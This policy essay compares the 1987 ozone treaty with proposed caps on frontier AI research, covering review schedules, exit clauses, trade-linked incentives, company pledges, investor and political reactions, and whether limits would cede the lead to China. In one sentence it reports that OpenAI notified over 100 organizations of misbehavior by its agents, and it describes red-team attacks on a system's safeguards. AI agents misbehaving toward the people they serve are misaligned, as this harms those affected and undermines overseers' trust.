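Governments could agree on some revisions in advance. For example, a treaty could lower the cap from 15 to 10 percent within a month if the panel found that research had doubled in speed. The 1987 ozone schedule worked a little like this, because its 50 percent cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An automatic trigger saves negotiating time, but it depends on accurate measurement. A company close to the threshold would have a strong reason to withhold its best model from the testers, and a false alarm could impose a damaging cut that nobody had the power to cancel.

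An agency with delegated power could respond to evidence that the drafters had not foreseen. The parties might let it set the cap anywhere between 5 and 25 percent and change it within days. Companies would then focus their lobbying on a few officials, and governments could replace any who refused to loosen the cap. The draft treaty to halt AI development limits emergency measures to 30 days to guard against abuse, but this also lets either the United States or China end such a measure by withholding approval.

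Short terms would force governments to look at new evidence. If every limit expired after six months, time horizons could grow only about threefold between decisions. But if governments can't agree on a renewal, an expiring limit leaves companies free to race, whereas an expiring exemption makes the rules stricter. Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of work, and that lobbyists would organize around the date. A stricter fallback limit would help, because companies would then want governments to reach an agreement.

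Frequent reviews also give governments more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that at each review there is a 10 percent chance that they give in to pressure and loosen a limit too early. With one review in four years, the risk is 10 percent. With a review every three months, it is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81 percent.

If governments loosened a limit, they could restore it at the next review, but engineers would keep what they had learned in the meantime. An agency should therefore be able to tighten a limit quickly on its own, while loosening one should require published evidence and a vote of the parties.

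### Relaxing and ending the limits

If limits could only tighten, people might lose AI's benefits long after the danger had passed. The ozone treaty offers little guidance here, since its parties never planned to bring CFCs back. Finke looked at the ozone agreements and seven others, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

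Finke assumes a ceiling on the compute used in a training run, which governments would raise in steps. The table gives Finke's grades for five possible conditions for raising it. The most important grade is for accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks whether people have dealt with the danger.

| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
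| None written in advance | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and society's defenses | High | Medium | Medium |

The last condition is the most accurate, but governments would have to define "enough". A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits, though governments might disagree with how it weighed mass unemployment against loss of control. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether attackers can make a model produce harmful output. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no tester broke through in all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied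 on the first result would have raised its ceiling too soon.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the ceiling at once, for five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. This reverses the order of the ozone agreements, in which research came before any binding cuts. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

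Starting with the limits makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but the expiry in Finke's proposal is a weak point. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. It would be safer to keep the ceiling in force by default and raise it in small steps, with several months of testing after each one. Governments would accept that default more readily if they could still leave the agreement.

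Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement will start building a large data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the notice period should give members time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

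Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still dispute whether its exit was legal. An AI agreement should at least keep inspectors in place until the notice period ends. Otherwise a departing country could begin a forbidden training run on the day it gave notice, and time horizons might double before anyone else was free to respond.

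## Whether companies and rival states would accept the limits

A state can refuse to join a treaty as easily as it can leave one. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that only about two dozen countries joined the ozone treaty at first. India, which planned to make and use more CFCs, stayed out. The parties won over the rest by threatening their trade and by offering them money and extra time to comply.

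### How the ozone treaty drew countries in

The treaty banned its parties from trading CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with countries outside it. Each new member therefore left outsiders with a smaller market. The parties also planned to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. They dropped that idea when experts found it was not feasible.

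According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the parties never had to carry out their threat of a trade ban. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained from the ban. Without it, a chemical company could have moved its factory to a country with no limits and sold the output back to members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also credits the trade rules with preventing such moves.

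Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. A country of 100 million people could use up to 30,000 tonnes a year in the meantime, but it eventually had to meet the same limits as everyone else. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that this grace period made the agreement less stable. A country could join for the trade benefits, build a CFC industry during the ten years, and then find it hard to give up.

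Money helped developing countries comply with the ozone treaty. In 1991 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of compliance. Each donor's share follows the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, and by June 2026 the total allocated to developing countries was $4.5 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. At their 35th meeting, in 2023, the parties approved a new funding round of just under $1 billion, the largest up to then (IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). The treaty's technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)), but in November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron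 una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

India joined the ozone treaty in 1992. By then its potential export market was shrinking, and the parties were offering to help pay for its phase-out. It probably needed both reasons to join. If it had only been offered payments, it could have held out for more, and a trade ban alone would have looked like rich countries punishing a poor one.

### Why joining paid once others had joined

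A country that keeps making CFCs still benefits when others stop, because everyone shares the same ozone layer. Economists call this free riding. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how linking cooperation to trade can change the incentive to free ride. In its game, five identical countries each decide whether to help supply something that benefits all of them. The table gives one country's payoff, which depends on how many of the other four join.

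| Rule | Choice | 0 others join | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade for everyone | Join | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Free trade for everyone | Stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Members and outsiders tax each other's goods | Join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Members and outsiders tax each other's goods | Stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

With free trade for everyone, a country always earns three points more by staying out, so all five stay out and get 17 each, although each would get 22 if they all joined. With the trade link, staying out is still better if two others have joined, by 15 points to 12. Once three others have joined, joining is better by 17 to 14, and the last country has an even stronger reason to join.

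The point at which joining starts to pay is

(number of other countries) / 2 + (gain from free riding) / (2 × gain from free trade with one country)

Here that is 4/2 + 3/(2 × 3) = 2.5, so a country would want to join only after three others had. If free trade with each country were worth one point instead of three, the result would be 3.5, and all four others would have to join first.

The trade link makes full membership possible but does not guarantee it, because nobody wants to go first. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students in Germany, in a game where a country that joins alone gets two points. When any single player could impose the link on the whole group, 15 of the 19 groups that tried it cooperated very successfully and the other four failed. When the link took effect only after three players had voted for it and bound themselves to cooperate, almost all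 of the 19 groups that tried it succeeded. When the gains from trade were lower and one player could impose the link, every group tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. When four votes were needed at those lower gains, three-quarters of the groups tried the link, and those groups succeeded.

The ozone negotiators used a similar rule. Their treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A country that ratified early therefore ran little risk of being bound by the limits almost alone.

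The model is less encouraging for AI. Its five countries are equals, so a few can start and draw in the others, but frontier AI has two main powers, and each is waiting for the other. The trade link also works only if free trade with all the others is worth more to a country than free riding. In the example, free trade is worth 12 points and free riding three. If free riding were worth 13, a country would stay out even after everyone else had joined. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage may well value free riding that highly. Showing it that the advantage is smaller, or that an uncontrolled AI would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else, would then do more good than threatening its trade.

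### What the companies have agreed to

On a Saturday in September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, and also lists Microsoft's chief executive as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had objected two days earlier. But a share cap would not necessarily hurt Nvidia, because it gives companies a reason to buy more chips.

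The executives agreed on much less than this suggests. Amodei wants a law that covers every frontier company and rules out a pause. OpenAI has not said where a limit on perplexity should start. Only Anthropic has adopted a waiting period, which lasts 14 days. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

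Public pledges are unlikely to provide that assurance. Before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, Barrett and Dannenberg ran another game, in which players contributed poker chips to a shared pot to prevent a catastrophe. The players knew only a range for the number of chips needed. In some rounds they reviewed one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris agreement. They then set higher goals and promised more, but contributed barely more than players without the reviews. AI companies are in much the same position, because they do not know how capable AI can become before control would fail. But a few companies that deal with one another for years can punish a broken promise more easily than strangers in a laboratory.

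A conditional pledge would be safer for a company to make. Each company could promise to obey a cap once all its main rivals had signed the same promise, so none would have to slow down alone. This is close to the voting rule that worked in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment. The pledge would also need penalties that someone other than the company imposes. Barrett blames the weakness of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, partly on penalties that countries had to impose on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit owed extra cuts in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it. Similarly, a company that has promised a 14-day wait can shorten it whenever the wait becomes expensive.

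American antitrust law makes such a deal risky because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and safety is a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Without the exemption that Sacks opposes, lawyers might well advise the laboratories against even a simple agreement not to build superintelligence. CFC makers did not face this problem because governments set the limits. A law that capped every frontier company would solve it the same way.

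### What investors would tolerate

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell in the days after the executives called for a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American economic output in 2027, so a company that cut its plans could hurt far more people than just its shareholders.

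Investors reacted differently to a smaller step. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model (Parekh, citing Reuters). The shares had sold for $83 when the company went public. One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors also had little to fear from the wait, which Lifland expects to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. They might react very differently to a cap that delayed it by a year.

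The design of a limit also matters to companies. A pause on all AI work would leave expensive chips idle, but Larsen and Dean's cap would shift them to serving paying customers. Their example company would have about 2.7 times as much compute for customers after the shift. If customers wanted that much, revenue could rise in the short term. The company would suffer later, when it needed a better model to keep those customers.

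### American politics

Voters seem to want AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the range does not show a trend. Democrats were more worried than Republicans wherever pollsters published results by party. People who think AI is moving too fast are not necessarily willing to give anything up to slow it, and methyl bromide users persuaded Congress to postpone a deadline that would have cost them money.

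The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States leads China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the government could add guardrails, but suspected "negative forces" of promoting the issue. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh), but to pass a cap into law they would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

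Even so, the government has shown that it can act abruptly. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

Leicht thinks American politicians will try to slow AI in the near future, and that the argument about China will no longer be enough to stop them. If nobody has prepared a workable design by then, politicians may shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute for customers. He advises writing the rules and building the means to enforce them beforehand. The 1985 convention gave the ozone negotiators a similar advantage.

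Leicht sorts the designs into three types, which have different political prospects:

- Input limits, such as a compute cap, are easy to agree on and even fit Sacks's view that companies should spend more compute on good products and less on self-improvement.
- Safety gates require a model to meet a standard before development continues. Companies and regulators would have to agree on the standard, which makes a gate harder to pass into law.
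- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time. They come closest to what supporters of pacing want, but they need a measure of progress that everyone trusts.

He would use all three in sequence. That order also makes political sense, because a government could introduce a cap while experts were still arguing over how to measure safety or progress.

Leicht also separates pacing from safety regulation. A person could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, so that society has time to adapt without such rules. He even presents pacing as a policy for people who like fast technology. If AI advances so quickly that it frightens politicians, they may put it under military-style control or nearly nationalize it, which would be much worse for the industry than a moderate cap. Accelerationists will find this persuasive only if they believe a crackdown is likely, and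 the events of June give them some reason to believe it.

### The case that limits would hand China the lead

An American limit binds only American companies. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. Larsen and Dean hope their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If the lead is four months and China keeps its present pace, that delay would mean China reaches an intelligence explosion about eight months before the United States.

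In that case the United States would have given up its lead without becoming any safer. The first superintelligence would come from a Chinese laboratory that had also been racing, and American safety researchers would have no influence over how it was built. This objection is much more serious than the one about lost sales. Amodei, who does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, accepts part of it.

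But China probably would not keep its present pace. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Chinese developers have probably stayed close partly by learning from American models and published research. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves.

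Parrack accepts that pacing would improve safety and asks only whether the United States can do so without falling behind China. He thinks it can, because its more important lead is in compute, of which it has about nine times as much as China. At equal capability, a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5). An American company could therefore slow its research a good deal and still keep up.

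How much it could slow down depends on whom it is racing. The table applies the same square-root rule to Larsen and Dean's example company, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. It assumes that the Chinese side always uses half its compute for research and the leading American company has a quarter of the country's compute. A figure of 1 means both sides go equally fast.

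| American company's research share | Speed relative to one Chinese company | Speed relative to all of China's compute in one project |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Under a 15 percent cap, the American company would just keep up with its Chinese counterpart. It would lose ground to a single national project, but slowly enough that a four-month lead would last nearly two years if China did not steal or copy anything. A 30 percent cap would preserve an advantage in both cases, but would leave less time for safety work.

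Parrack also expects the extra compute to matter after the research is done. If both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy or its armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. That figure is slightly too high, because several American companies do the same research separately. If four of them each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14.

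Pacing might not slow the United States much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to improve their security. Without better security, China could erase most of the American lead overnight by stealing a model.

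### Where the reply could fail

One of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while the United States cannot. Judging by the table, this would be a serious problem under a tight cap but a manageable one under a loose cap. The American government could also let its companies share some research, though it would then have to decide who got the benefits.

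The most serious of the three possibilities is that export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China, might fail. If the overall ratio fell from nine to three, the leading American company would only just keep up with a pooled Chinese project even without a cap. Under a 15 percent cap, it would go about half as fast. Anyone who supports a unilateral cap for Parrack's reasons should therefore also want strict chip controls.

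Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. The United States and China can't see each other's unreleased models, so China might pull ahead before Americans noticed. A cap could include a rule to loosen it if there was good evidence of a Chinese breakthrough. But American companies would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and their government might believe them.

These objections concern a slowdown of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead could last, so the United States needs a deal with China. He wants a pause partly because it would show the Chinese government that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China too. The plan is sensible if the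 lead survives the pause, but trying to slow China could easily ruin the trust that a later deal would need.

Parekh notes that in September neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the executives' call for a slower pace. Each could reasonably suspect that the other's companies would ignore the call.

### Whether chip access could work like the trade ban

The ozone treaty's parties threatened to cut off trade that outsiders still had. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, since every frontier developer needs them and only a few factories can make them. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it has little left to threaten. It can instead offer to relax those controls if China accepts limits and inspections.

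That offer would be valuable to China, but it would weaken Parrack's reason for thinking that America can safely slow down. If China received enough chips to double its compute, the American advantage would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The United States could limit the danger by selling chips only for inspected data centers and only for serving customers. But if the deal collapsed, China would still have the chips, whereas a country that left the ozone treaty would not have kept a stockpile of what gave its rivals their main advantage.

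China could also retaliate by, for example, withholding the rare earth metals that many industries need. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation raises the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile. Barrett adds that more severe threats are usually less believable, because carrying them out hurts the country that makes them. American manufacturers are already losing sales because of chip controls, and Huang and Amodei have disagreed over China all year.

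The approach is more promising for other countries. A government that wants large data centers but has no chip industry is in roughly the position India was in before 1992. If the United States, its allies and eventually China sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted the limits, a developer could not escape a cap by moving abroad. Countries in the agreement could reinforce this by banning AI services from outside it, much as the ozone treaty banned products containing CFCs. A ban on goods designed with the help of forbidden AI would be as impractical as the one on circuit boards, because customs officers could not identify those goods.

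A grace period would be much riskier than it was for CFCs. Developing countries used so little of the chemicals per person that ten extra years did not threaten the countries that cut first. But even six months of unrestricted research might be enough for China to overcome an American lead of about that length. Setting the same fixed ceiling in chip-hours for every company would give China some of the benefit of a grace period without delaying its limits. If the ceiling equaled 15 percent of the leading American company's compute, the leading Chinese company could still use just over half of its own compute. China would give up little at first, and the United States would keep its head start, though it would no longer advance faster than China.

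A fund could not pay frontier companies to slow down. In 35 years the ozone fund has allocated less than half of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026. A fund could still help poorer countries that agree not to host unmonitored research, by giving them access to existing models for their schools and hospitals, and it could pay for inspections. If monitoring cost 10 percent of the hardware's price, Cankaya's upper target, monitoring a data center with $10 billion worth of chips would cost about $1 billion, roughly what the parties approved for the ozone fund in 2023.
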